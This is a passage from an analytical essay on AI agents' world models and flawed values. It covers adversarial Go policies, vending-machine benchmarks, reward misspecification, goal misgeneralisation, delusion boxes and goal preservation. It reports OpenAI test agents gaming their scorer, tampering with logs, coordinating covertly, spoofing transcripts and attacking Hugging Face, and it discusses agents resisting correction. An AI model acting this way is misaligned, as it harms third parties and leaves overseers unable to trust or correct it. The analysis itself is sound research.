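These results are consistent with the theorems, because naming a legal next turn is close to the one-step tasks for which Richens and colleagues proved that an agent needs no model of its environment. Driving across the city with some streets closed is a much deeper goal, so an incoherent map should cause failures there. Still, the results make it unwise to infer a good world model from good predictions alone.

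Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about language models trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In a well-known 2022 experiment, one such model had an internal representation of the board. According to Richens and Everitt, when experimenters altered this representation, the model changed its predictions to match, even for boards unlike any in its training. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites later work that found the Othello model's representation of the game to be fragmented.

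Part of the disagreement is about method. Researchers often look for a world model with a *probe*, a small program trained to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. According to the 2026 paper, a probe may seem to reveal a sound world model where there isn't one, and the paper's own tests use adversarial sequences of moves instead. Richens and colleagues note that a test based only on behaviour can miss knowledge that an agent has but doesn't show in its choices, for example because it plans badly. Finding a representation of the board inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network will use it whenever it needs to.

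### Losing at Go

An opponent who looks for an agent's errors can find ones that ordinary play rarely reveals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. The programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human. They won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

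The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could understand it and use it to win consistently without help from a computer. The core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained against the attack.

A Go program's world model is unusually good in one respect, because the program is given the rules and can predict perfectly what the board will look like after any move. It can't work through every continuation, so it has to learn to estimate which side is likely to win. These estimates had been good enough to beat every human who played normally, but the adversaries led the game to positions where the estimates were badly wrong.

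In terms of the theorems, a new opponent is a change in the environment, because the same move now leads to different replies. KataGo had done well against the opponents it had met, but that didn't guarantee it would do well after every such change. The effect resembles the optimizer's curse, except that here an opponent searches for the positions KataGo overrates most.

KataGo was far better at Go than the people who beat it, but it lost to a plan it didn't recognize. Most of an agent's environment isn't trying to defeat it, so the 97% figure doesn't indicate how often a similar system would fail in ordinary use. The figure matters more for an agent that competes with others for something they want, because its rivals have a reason to study its mistakes. The more the agent holds, the stronger that reason becomes.

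### Running a vending machine

Business simulations are closer to the case of an agent that receives resources and an objective. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job is very simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorates over long runs. *Vending-Bench* is meant to isolate "long-term coherence", the ability to keep working sensibly at a task over a long period. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated that this was the ability language models were missing to become useful "digital co-workers".

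A newer edition, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each running one vending machine. Developers have since built similar tests around online shops and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026) surveys these tests and introduces another. Most tests of language agents end when the agent completes a task or a conversation, but in these simulations earlier decisions keep affecting the business, so stock from a bad order in March can still take up space and tie up cash in June.

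An agent could lose money in such a test because it has a false idea of what customers will pay, because it has lost track of what is already on order, or because it plans badly with correct information. The first two are faults in its world model, one about how things work and the other about their current state. *AutoVend* makes the general point that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails, so it links performance to individual sites and events there. Other recent benchmarks trace gains and losses to particular actions.

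An agent in *Vending-Bench* that handles each simple task well at first and badly later is more likely to have lost track of the current state of the business than to hold a fixed false belief about customers, which would do damage from the start. This isn't conclusive, because a false belief that led to slightly wrong prices might take months to empty an account. But extra resources could easily make losing track worse, since an agent with twenty machines has twenty times as much stock to keep in mind as an agent with one.

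These simulations are limited in what they can show about whether power helps an agent succeed, because an agent that makes money in them gains resources and achieves its objective at the same time. *Vending-Bench* is therefore a better measure of whether an agent can gain a kind of power than of whether that power would help it achieve something else. *Vending-Bench* notes that the abilities to acquire capital and manage resources are potentially dual-use, meaning that they could also serve harmful ends.

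The competitive version also departs from the theorems' assumption that transition probabilities stay fixed. A price that sold well last month may fail this month because another agent has changed its price. An agent with an accurate model of customers would still need a model of its rivals.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked a real organisation, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done and why.

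The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of their skill at computer attacks. Greenblatt (2026), in his summary of the findings, reports that they developed a universal cheat for it within four hours. They then worked together for days on ways to trick the scorer, the program that marked their work, into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs along the way. There were about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to isolate it from the others. They coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary account, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

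METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, they knew they didn't understand the scorer. They were more like the robot that realises it doesn't know the code and looks for the owner than the robot that confidently enters 123456. They had a reason to seek access because it might fill a gap in their world model.

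The stream agent, by contrast, is too certain of its map to look for information. Good's theorem supports looking first only when the observation is free. The agent's own objective determines what counts as free, and an objective concerned only with a score may not include harm to Hugging Face.

Whether the agents succeeded depends on whether their aim was to find a cheat or to get credit for it. They found one quickly, but their days of further work suggest that the scorer didn't simply accept it. They also reached a real organisation's systems, but that isn't evidence that they understood the scorer correctly or that the access helped them understand it better.

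It is even harder to tell what they believed about their situation. An agent might attack a real company because its world model is false and it believes the company is part of the test, or because its objective leads it to pursue the score even though it knows the company is not part of the test. Transcripts of the agent's reasoning might help distinguish these explanations, but they are weak evidence of its beliefs if it can falsify them, and by noze's account 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed.

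## Flawed values, and by whose standard they are flawed

If an agent attacks a real company while knowing that the company isn't part of its test, any flaw is in its values rather than its world model. People judge an agent's values by at least four standards: what its designers intended, what their reward or instruction specifies, what morality requires, and what the agent would endorse on reflection. The same agent can meet one of these standards and fail another.

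### Four verdicts on the gauge agent

The gauge agent's only objective is a high reading, so if it can use the basin gate, it may hold the reading at 100 and leave the reservoir at 60 instead of bringing both to 90.

This objective is flawed by the standard of what the town intended, because the town wanted water. The agent still hasn't failed by its own standard, since it has everything it was pursuing.

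Whether the agent also departs from what the town *specified* depends on how the engineers trained it. If they rewarded high readings, the agent scores well on the reward, but the reward itself is wrong. This is *reward misspecification*. If they instead sent a diver to measure the real depth and rewarded that, the agent may still have come to pursue the reading because the gauge and the diver always agreed during training. In that case the reward was right, but the agent learned the wrong goal and scores badly on the reward when the reading and the depth differ. This is *goal misgeneralisation*. In both cases, the agent can fully achieve the goal it actually pursues.

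*Morality* is a standard that the town can fail as well as the agent. If the town orders the agent to fill the reservoir by cutting off a downstream village's water, and the agent wants only to carry out such orders, its values match both the town's intention and its specification, but they are still bad. An agent that refused would have flawed values by the town's standard. The obedient agent doesn't fail by its own standard either, unless, as Socrates thought, everyone already wants what is really good.

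An agent whose values are flawed by the standard of *reflection* does in some sense fail itself. Suppose the gauge agent cared about readings only as a sign of water, and would realize this if it thought the matter through. Filling the basin would then frustrate something it wants. But the agent in the example knows that the reservoir is at 60, and it would not mind however long it thought about it.

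The basin gate gives this agent 10 more units of reading and leaves the town with 30 fewer units of water. The agent's power therefore helps it achieve its own objective but hinders someone else's.

### A measure that becomes a target

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on a *proxy* reward and scored them on a different, "true" one. In one simulation, the agent drives a car that has to join a busy highway from a ramp. The true reward favours short commutes and the proxy favours a high average speed, goals that sound similar. Agents with small neural networks let the car merge, which slows the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks keep the car stopped on the ramp. Nobody on the highway has to brake, so the average speed rises, but the stopped car never finishes its commute, so the average commute becomes much longer.

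Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin treatment and an Atari game. With five of them, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five cases it fell abruptly at a certain level of capability. Yet most of the proxies correlated positively with the true reward, even when measured on the behaviour of the fully trained agents.

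A larger network mainly makes an agent better at working out what to do. Pan and colleagues also varied the agent's means, by giving the car finer control over its acceleration, and its information, by having the simulated population take more virus tests. In both experiments the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell, though only slightly in the epidemic simulation. So better means and better information can each make the outcome worse by the designers' standard, even when the agent's own score barely changes.

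Some of these failures depend on whose standard counts as "true". The insulin agent minimised the patient's health risk, while the true reward was the expected cost to a patient who is short of money. Larger networks protected patients better against dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin, and at $0.32 a unit this cost more than it saved in emergency visits at $1,350 each. A patient with good insurance might still have preferred the larger networks. The Atari game is a counterexample, because a flawed reward still led larger agents to do better by the true one, which was points scored. Agents rewarded for staying alive while shooting as little as possible flew better as they grew larger, and so passed more of the checkpoints that earn points.

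The general principle is Goodhart's law, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) states as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". The paper applies it to the reward models that developers train on people's preferences and then use to score a language model's answers. It writes the reward as

$$r=\alpha\,q+(1-\alpha)\,s$$

where $q$ is how acceptable an answer really is, $s$ is a spurious feature that people happened to reward, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, says how well the reward is aligned.

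Suppose the spurious feature is flattery and $\alpha$ is 0.6. An honest answer with $q=0.9$ and $s=0.1$ gets a reward of 0.58. A flattering answer with $q=0.5$ and $s=0.9$ gets 0.66, so a system that picks the highest reward flatters. If every answer were equally flattering, the same reward would rank them correctly. The measure fails only when the agent can change the spurious feature separately, as the gauge agent can once it has the basin gate.

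The optimizer's curse also leads an agent to choose options whose scores are too high, but that agent then gets less of what it values than it expected. The flattering system gets the reward it was trying to get, and only the people who wanted good answers are disappointed.

### What the objective leaves out

An objective can also be flawed because it omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so at some point increasing one means reducing another.

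Their example is a system that recommends content on a website. The designers care equally about ad revenue $a$, quality of engagement $b$, diversity of content $c$ and community well-being $d$:

$$U=a+b+c+d,\qquad a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2\le 100$$

Well-being is very hard to measure, so they tell the system to maximise only revenue and quality. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0, that revenue and quality each start at 2, and that diversity and well-being each start at 6. The table shows the system as it improves its score.

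| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's objective | Designers' utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Both columns rise at first, and at 20 the designers' score reaches the highest possible value. The system then keeps going and leaves the designers worse off than they were at the start. The last step is the worst trade-off, since it raises the system's score by 0.14 and lowers the designers' by 1.86.

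Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could sacrifice a little of it and use the freed resources for something its objective includes. How much the person loses therefore depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. In the example, the loss stops at 14.1 because no attribute can fall below 0. A second theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility can fall below any given level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and moving the world a long way in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

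In this model, a larger budget helps the designers, but the system's ability to change things its objective omits hurts them. Doubling the budget from 100 to 200 raises the designers' final utility from 14.1 to 20, because diversity and well-being are already at their lowest and the extra resources go into things that the designers also value. If the system can't lower diversity or well-being at all, the designers end up with 19.5 on the original budget and 28 on the doubled one. Outside the model, these two kinds of power are hard to separate, since an agent with money can usually buy access.

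The designers could also watch the process and change the objective once utility stops rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates like this can guarantee improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and doesn't stop them from changing its objective. A powerful agent might not meet the last two conditions.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

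*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the other fault, in which an agent trained with a correct reward learns to pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then moved it, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles expertly, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this failure much rarer.

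In another game, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth picking up. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue an instrumental goal as if it were a final one. An agent might learn to value money or access in the same way if these had always been useful in training, and it would then seek power whether or not power helped it do anything else.

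Langosco and colleagues suggest that a misgeneralised goal may be more dangerous than plain incompetence, because a competent agent can use its abilities to bring about very bad states. But a single mistake can do just as much harm. The stream agent and the gauge agent both leave the town with 60, but only the stream agent would want to stop if it understood what was happening.

It isn't always clear what such an agent's own goal is. The CoinRun agent has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward. The part that estimates reward gave the highest value to standing at the wall where the coin used to be. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the part that chooses actions sent the agent straight through it all 114 times it got there. Because the two parts favor different behavior, "by its own lights" may have no single meaning for this agent.

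Varied training helps, but standard training gives rare cases very little weight. If the coin is away from the end of the level in one level in a thousand, an agent that ignores it loses at most 0.01 points on average, and training may never correct the habit. If training instead minimises regret in the *worst* level, the same habit counts as a loss of all 10 points. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises the worst expected regret. Both approaches still need levels where the coin is away from the end, and designers may not think to include them.

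Similar problems appear in language models. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) shows models examples in which a deeper value and a superficial preference always go together, then separates the two. For instance, a person's choices might all have been both fair and formally worded, and the model must then pick between a fair, casual option and an unfair, formal one. Nine widely used models followed the superficial preference. Larger models weren't reliably better, and even when explicitly told to follow the deeper value, models did so less often than chance. The benchmark tests what models pick up from examples of choices, so it doesn't directly show what they would pursue as agents.

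Identical training examples can also produce different values. In 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, trained two models on documents explaining preferences about cheese. One model's documents attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other's attributed them to pro-American values. Anthropic then trained both models on the same examples of cheese preferences, and each generalised to the value described in its documents.

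A related experiment was less encouraging about whether designers can use this to choose how values generalise. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI improved its behaviour on tests close to the training material. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it scored about the same as a model trained on documents about badly behaved AI. OpenAI describes these as early negative results.

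### Does experience correct values as it corrects beliefs?

If the reservoir fails to rise, the stream agent has evidence that its map is wrong, but nothing the gauge agent could observe would be evidence against wanting a high reading.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, uses this contrast to argue that capabilities generalise further than *alignment*, the match between a system's goals and what people want from it. A system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and then "reality hits back". There is more or less one right answer to what the world is like, so training pushes every system towards it. But many different utility functions are coherent, and no feedback from the world corrects one that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. Yudkowsky's main example is evolution,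 which selected our ancestors strictly for leaving descendants. Human abilities later extended as far as landing on the Moon, while human desires lost much of their connection with reproduction.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a forum post from Goodfire AI, applies the argument to a single agent. Suppose a flaw in the training data gives a model the hunch that logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. Eventually its code fails, or its simulation of a suspension bridge goes wrong, and it finds the error on its own. Now suppose that training meant to make the model nice also gives it a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this desire and even decide to change something, but it will decide by its current values, so it could just as well give up being nice as give up the desire.

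Beren Millidge defends the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He points out that a reward model is often a small addition to a large network, which suggests that judging outcomes is easier than producing them. Checking a proof is also easier than finding one, and young children know what they want well before they can get it. Language models can learn about human values from ordinary text because people love to discuss them. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also assume that it is bad, but it has no equally simple way to handle uncertainty about how to achieve an outcome.

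Most of these points concern an agent's ability to judge outcomes as people would. That ability is knowledge, so it belongs to the world model, and the gauge agent could have all of it. It might predict word for word what the council will say about the basin. But Yudkowsky's claim is about which objective drives the agent's choices. Millidge's arguments bear on that claim only if designers can make an agent act on its good judgement, and he says he doesn't completely understand how to do this for agents that don't choose by explicit planning. He also accepts that an agent optimising directly against a reward model, without restraint, may find the outcomes that the reward model misjudges.

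*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) weakens his point about small reward models. It finds that these models keep value biases from the language models they are built on, and that the biases are surprisingly durable when researchers vary the source and quantity of the preference data. A small addition to a language model may work well partly because the language model already contains most of the values, good or bad.

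Values can generalise widely. In a paper on training beneficial behaviour, OpenAI cites research in which models that learned narrow misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, became misaligned more broadly. This supports Millidge's view that values aren't especially fragile, but it doesn't show that the values that spread will be good.

Yudkowsky's contrast between beliefs and values is also less sharp than it appears. Experience never corrected the overconfident policymaker, and it corrects the robot only after it has jammed the safe. People can also supply some of the feedback on values that nature doesn't. Engineers who inspect the reservoir can retrain the gauge agent, just as Langosco and colleagues improved their agent by moving some of the coins. Evolution involved no such inspection or retraining, so it is weak evidence about designers who use them.

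Even so, an agent has a reason to find and fix its false beliefs, because they get in the way of whatever it wants. It has no such reason to fix values that only other people consider flawed. Those people have to correct the values, and an agent with enough power may be able to stop them. Power can therefore make an agent's beliefs easier to correct, by giving it better instruments and more trials, while making its values harder to correct.

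### Would a highly intelligent agent give up a bad goal?

If greater intelligence led to better goals, more capable agents would be less worrying. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI catastrophe overlooks the possibility that a highly intelligent agent could question its goals. The case rests on the premise that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control of it, and on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think these premises use "intelligence" in different senses. Escaping human control would take *general* intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given ends. If they are right, the argument is invalid. An AI with enough general intelligence to escape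 human control might also be able to ask whether its goals are worth pursuing.

One can repair the argument by using the instrumental meaning throughout. The question is then whether an agent could escape human control just by being good at choosing means, and it seems that it could. An agent that wants to outwit people has to predict what they will do, including how they reason about right and wrong, but it can predict moral reasoning without being moved by it. The gauge agent can ask what the gauge is for and correctly answer that it is for measuring water, but learning this about the town gives it no reason to stop. The best-known version of this reply is Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. The forum post from Goodfire AI likewise says that the main obstacle isn't AI systems misunderstanding what their supervisors want.

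Reflection can still change a good deal. An agent that collected keys only to open chests would stop when it realised it had enough. To revise a *final* goal, an agent must judge it by something else it values, and an agent that cares only about the gauge values nothing else. An agent whose many values are in some tension might well give one up for the sake of the rest.

Müller and Cannon's objection is therefore most plausible for agents with a rich mixture of human values, which models that learn from human writing may have. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. Thorstad thinks that models with this much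 moral understanding are far less prone to exploit a careless instruction. He also expects misgeneralisation to narrow as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments, and says that no known example is nearly severe enough to cause a catastrophe. An agent that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea also has flawed values, but it would give little cause for concern.

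In his example, the model understood the intended meaning and also sided with it. But this was in a conversation, where it had nothing to lose by refusing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being scored, and they spent days trying to trick the scorer. *Deep Value Benchmark* also suggests that models often miss the deeper value behind a choice, and larger models don't reliably do better. The experiments by Pan and colleagues are weaker evidence against Thorstad, because they used simple systems with hand-written rewards, and he already grants that such rewards can be badly wrong.

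None of this shows that bad goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another forum post, criticizes people for moving from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an intelligent agent *could* have almost any goal, to a much stronger claim about what AI systems will probably want. The criticism is fair, because we can't use the thesis to predict which goals a given kind of training will produce. But the thesis does imply that we can't count on intelligence alone to correct an agent's values.

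An agent may also have a lot of power without being especially intelligent. Müller and Cannon's objection concerns a superintelligence that escapes human control through its own abilities. The gauge agent needed no such abilities if the town council gave it control of the basin gate. People can give an agent power by handing over accounts, machinery and access long before it is able to question its goals, and it may never question them.

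## Objectives that fail by the agent's own standard

The gauge agent achieves its objective, whatever happens to the town's water. But some faults in an objective make the agent fail by its own standard. The objective may refer to things that turn out not to exist, or the agent may be able to fake its own evidence of success. The agent may also lose the objective before achieving it, or never have had a settled one.

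### When a better world model has no place for the goal

A more accurate world model can leave an agent unable to interpret its own objective. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its objective defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new world model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case the objective no longer determines which states are good. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment. The agent now predicts better, but it can't plan or benefit from more power until it works out what its goal means in the new model.

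De Blanc proposes translating the new model back into the old one. For each state $s$ of the new model, a translation $\phi$ gives the probability that $s$ corresponds to each state $r$ of the old model. The new utility of $s$ is then the average of the old utilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_r \phi(r\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(r)$$

The hard part is choosing $\phi$. He wants the choice to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. He therefore looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one translates the current state into the old model, makes the prediction there, and translates the result back. The best pair brings these indirect predictions as close as possible to the direct ones, for both the next state and the agent's sensor readings.

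He tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the translation his program found. The last column applies the translation to a different goal, standing in the old cell 3.

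| New cell | Corresponds to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Old cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Old cell 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Old cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Old cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. If it had kept the label "cell 4", it would have stopped one step short.

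The fit isn't perfect. Moving right from the new cell 3 always leads to the new cell 4, but the roundabout prediction gives cell 4 only a 36% chance and cell 5 a 50% chance. This error does no harm here because the agent's goal concerns an end of the corridor, which looks the same in both models. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. Even for this corridor, his program reached several different answers, and he reports the best of ten runs.

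There is also reason to doubt the criterion itself. Suppose an agent wants the town's reservoir full, and a survey reveals that the reservoir is two pools, only one of which supplies the town. The agent's old map has no state for one pool being full and the other empty. A translation chosen for its predictions will match this new state to an old one based on how the water behaves and what the gauge shows, neither of which depends on which pool people drink from. Correcting the map could therefore turn an adequate objective into a bad one. If the agent kept the old map to avoid this, it would keep making the old map's mistakes.

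One possible solution is to define the objective in terms of what the agent observes. The agent can still recognise a reading of 100 even if its beliefs about water change. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, works this way and always tries to maximise the values on its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world. The reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

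### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this kind of manipulation. They imagined a *delusion box*, a device that an agent can choose to use and that changes what it observes. An agent could use it to turn every observation into the one it would most like to see. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) report their conclusions about four kinds of agent:

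- A *reinforcement-learning agent*, which tries to maximise a reward signal, uses the box. Inside, it gets the highest possible reward of 1 at every step, and outside it gets less than 1 on average.
- A *goal-seeking agent*, which tries to reach a goal as quickly as possible, also uses the box.
- A *prediction-seeking agent* uses it because the box's output is easier to predict than the outside world.
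- A *knowledge-seeking agent*, which looks for environments it knows nothing about, doesn't use it consistently.

As *Model-based Utility Functions* points out, Ring and Orseau write their arguments formally but don't give complete proofs. The arguments also depend on the agent's estimate of the probability that such a box exists. Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent averages a reward of 0.8 per step and would have to search for a box for ten steps without reward. With a discount rate of 0.99, it should search only if it thinks the box has more than a 42% chance of existing. With a discount rate of 0.999, which makes it look about ten times as far ahead, a 4% chance is enough. So the patience that helps an agent carry out long plans also makes it more willing to search for a way to deceive itself.

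"Deceive" may be the wrong word, though, because these agents succeed completely by their own standards, just as the gauge agent does when it fills the basin. The reinforcement-learning agent's objective is high reward signals, and it gets them in the box. The prediction-seeker gets observations it can predict.

The box gives the goal-seeking agent what it wants only if its goal is to *observe* a full reservoir. An agent that wants the reservoir to *be* full would stay out if it understood the box, because it would predict that only the reading would change. It would enter only by mistake, for example because it thought the box was a pump. Its readings would then show a full reservoir, so it would have no reason to look for the error. Control of its own sensors is therefore a dangerous kind of power for an agent with a false world model, because a single mistake can remove the evidence that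 would have corrected it.

An objective defined over observations keeps its meaning when the agent's world model changes, but it gives the agent a reason to use the delusion box. A well-informed agent avoids the box if its objective is defined over the world, but an ontological crisis can leave that objective without a clear meaning. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it wants knowledge, but *Model-based Utility Functions* regards this objective as too specialised to help with the variety of agents that people design.

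### Would a rational agent keep its goal?

An agent may stop wanting something before getting it. Omohundro and Bostrom expect capable agents to guard against this, because changing their goals would be a loss by the standard of their current goals. Gallow lists preserving one's desires among the means that supposedly serve many different ends.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that an agent can drop a goal without violating means-rationality.

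Their example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She never failed to take the means to a goal she had, because on Monday she hadn't yet missed any cake, and by Tuesday eating cake was no longer her goal. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon theirs. They claim only that an agent that abandoned its goal wouldn't be irrational.

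Many readers will feel that Ronya made her mistake on Monday. In the forum discussion of the paper, one critic argues this with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. When she decides not to press it, she still wants a blue wall, so she is rejecting a necessary means to her own goal. Southan and his co-authors, who had anticipated this objection, reply that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal if it will no longer have the goal when the failure comes. The critic answers that neglecting the necessary means is itself irrational, whether or not the agent ever counts as having failed.

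Another participant in the discussion separates two ways an agent could evaluate its future. Let $V_0$ be its present utility function, $V_t$ the one it will have at time $t$, and $s_t$ the state of the world then. The agent could maximise either

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\Big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips a day for two days, or make 10 on the first day, then switch to wanting cakes and bake 30 on the second. Keeping the goal scores 20 under both formulas. Switching scores 10 under the first formula, which counts only paperclips, and 40 under the second, which counts whatever the agent wants at the time. An agent that used the second formula and could rewrite itself would immediately give itself very easy goals, which is much like entering the delusion box.

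Southan says the argument doesn't assume the second formula. He thinks abandoning a goal doesn't have to satisfy anything, and doesn't frustrate anything either, because failures stop mattering once the goal is gone. Some goals do work like this. For example, a woman might plan to go dancing on Saturday only if she still feels like it. If she doesn't, she loses nothing by staying at home. But an ordinary utility function over outcomes has no such condition. If Marian assigns a utility of 1 to a blue wall and 0 to anything else, her expected utility is 1 if she presses the button and 0 if she doesn't.

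The timing argument therefore refutes at most the claim that *every* rational agent has an instrumental reason to protect its goals. It doesn't affect the prediction for agents that maximise a fixed utility function. Southan finds it plausible that AI systems will have self-preserving preferences, for instance because developers build them to resemble people, but points out that this argument needs more assumptions than Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to make.

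### Successors with goals of their own

An agent that does want to keep its goal has a reason to be careful about improving itself. According to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, AI systems that can improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with any goal. But Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI system that builds a better version of itself must get something more capable than itself to share its goals, which is the same problem its own builders have.

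His example is a paperclip-making system, AI1, that considers creating an improved version, AI2. AI1 might give AI2 a copy of the function that rewarded AI1 in training. If that function rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, AI2 will compete with AI1 for metal and probably win. AI1 could avoid this by having both systems optimise one shared function, so that whatever counts as success for AI2 also counts for AI1.

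Sharing the function still isn't enough if AI1 learned the wrong goal from it. AI1 may have earned its rewards by bending metal and come to value bending for its own sake, much as the game-playing agent came to collect useless keys. AI2, trained on the same function, might discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting. AI2 would then be an improvement by the standard of the shared function but a disaster by AI1's, because it uses metal that AI1 wants to bend. AI1 can't copy its real goal into AI2 either, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that neither people nor AI1 can yet interpret. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib adds that AI2 wouldn't want to change back, because it would want to preserve its new goals.

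Salib considers two safer methods. AI1 could make exact copies of itself, but if its goal is to maximise the metal *it* bends, each copy will be a rival. It could also run on faster hardware, which he thinks is relatively low-risk. But that might require something as conspicuous as building a chip factory, and a mind that runs much faster might still develop different priorities.

Whether AI1 should take the risk depends on how much it could gain. Suppose AI1 can bend 10 tonnes of metal, a successor that shared its goal could bend 50, and a successor with another goal would bend none. If AI1 wants as much bent metal as possible, it should build the successor whenever the chance of passing on its goal is above 20%. If the successor could bend 1,000 tonnes, the chance need only be above 1%. An agent that can already fill 90% of the reservoir needs a chance above 90%, even if a successor that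 shared its goal would certainly fill it. Salib's argument is therefore more convincing for agents whose objectives leave little room for improvement than for agents that always want more.

It also requires the agent to see the danger. An agent that is wrongly sure its successor will share its goal will build one whatever the real odds, and may lose everything it cared about. Salib therefore asks in what order AI systems will gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor. A system has a reason to wait if it recognises the risk before it can align a successor, but it never needs to pause if it can align its successors before it can improve itself. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest, so he predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, at least if the decision is up to AI systems.

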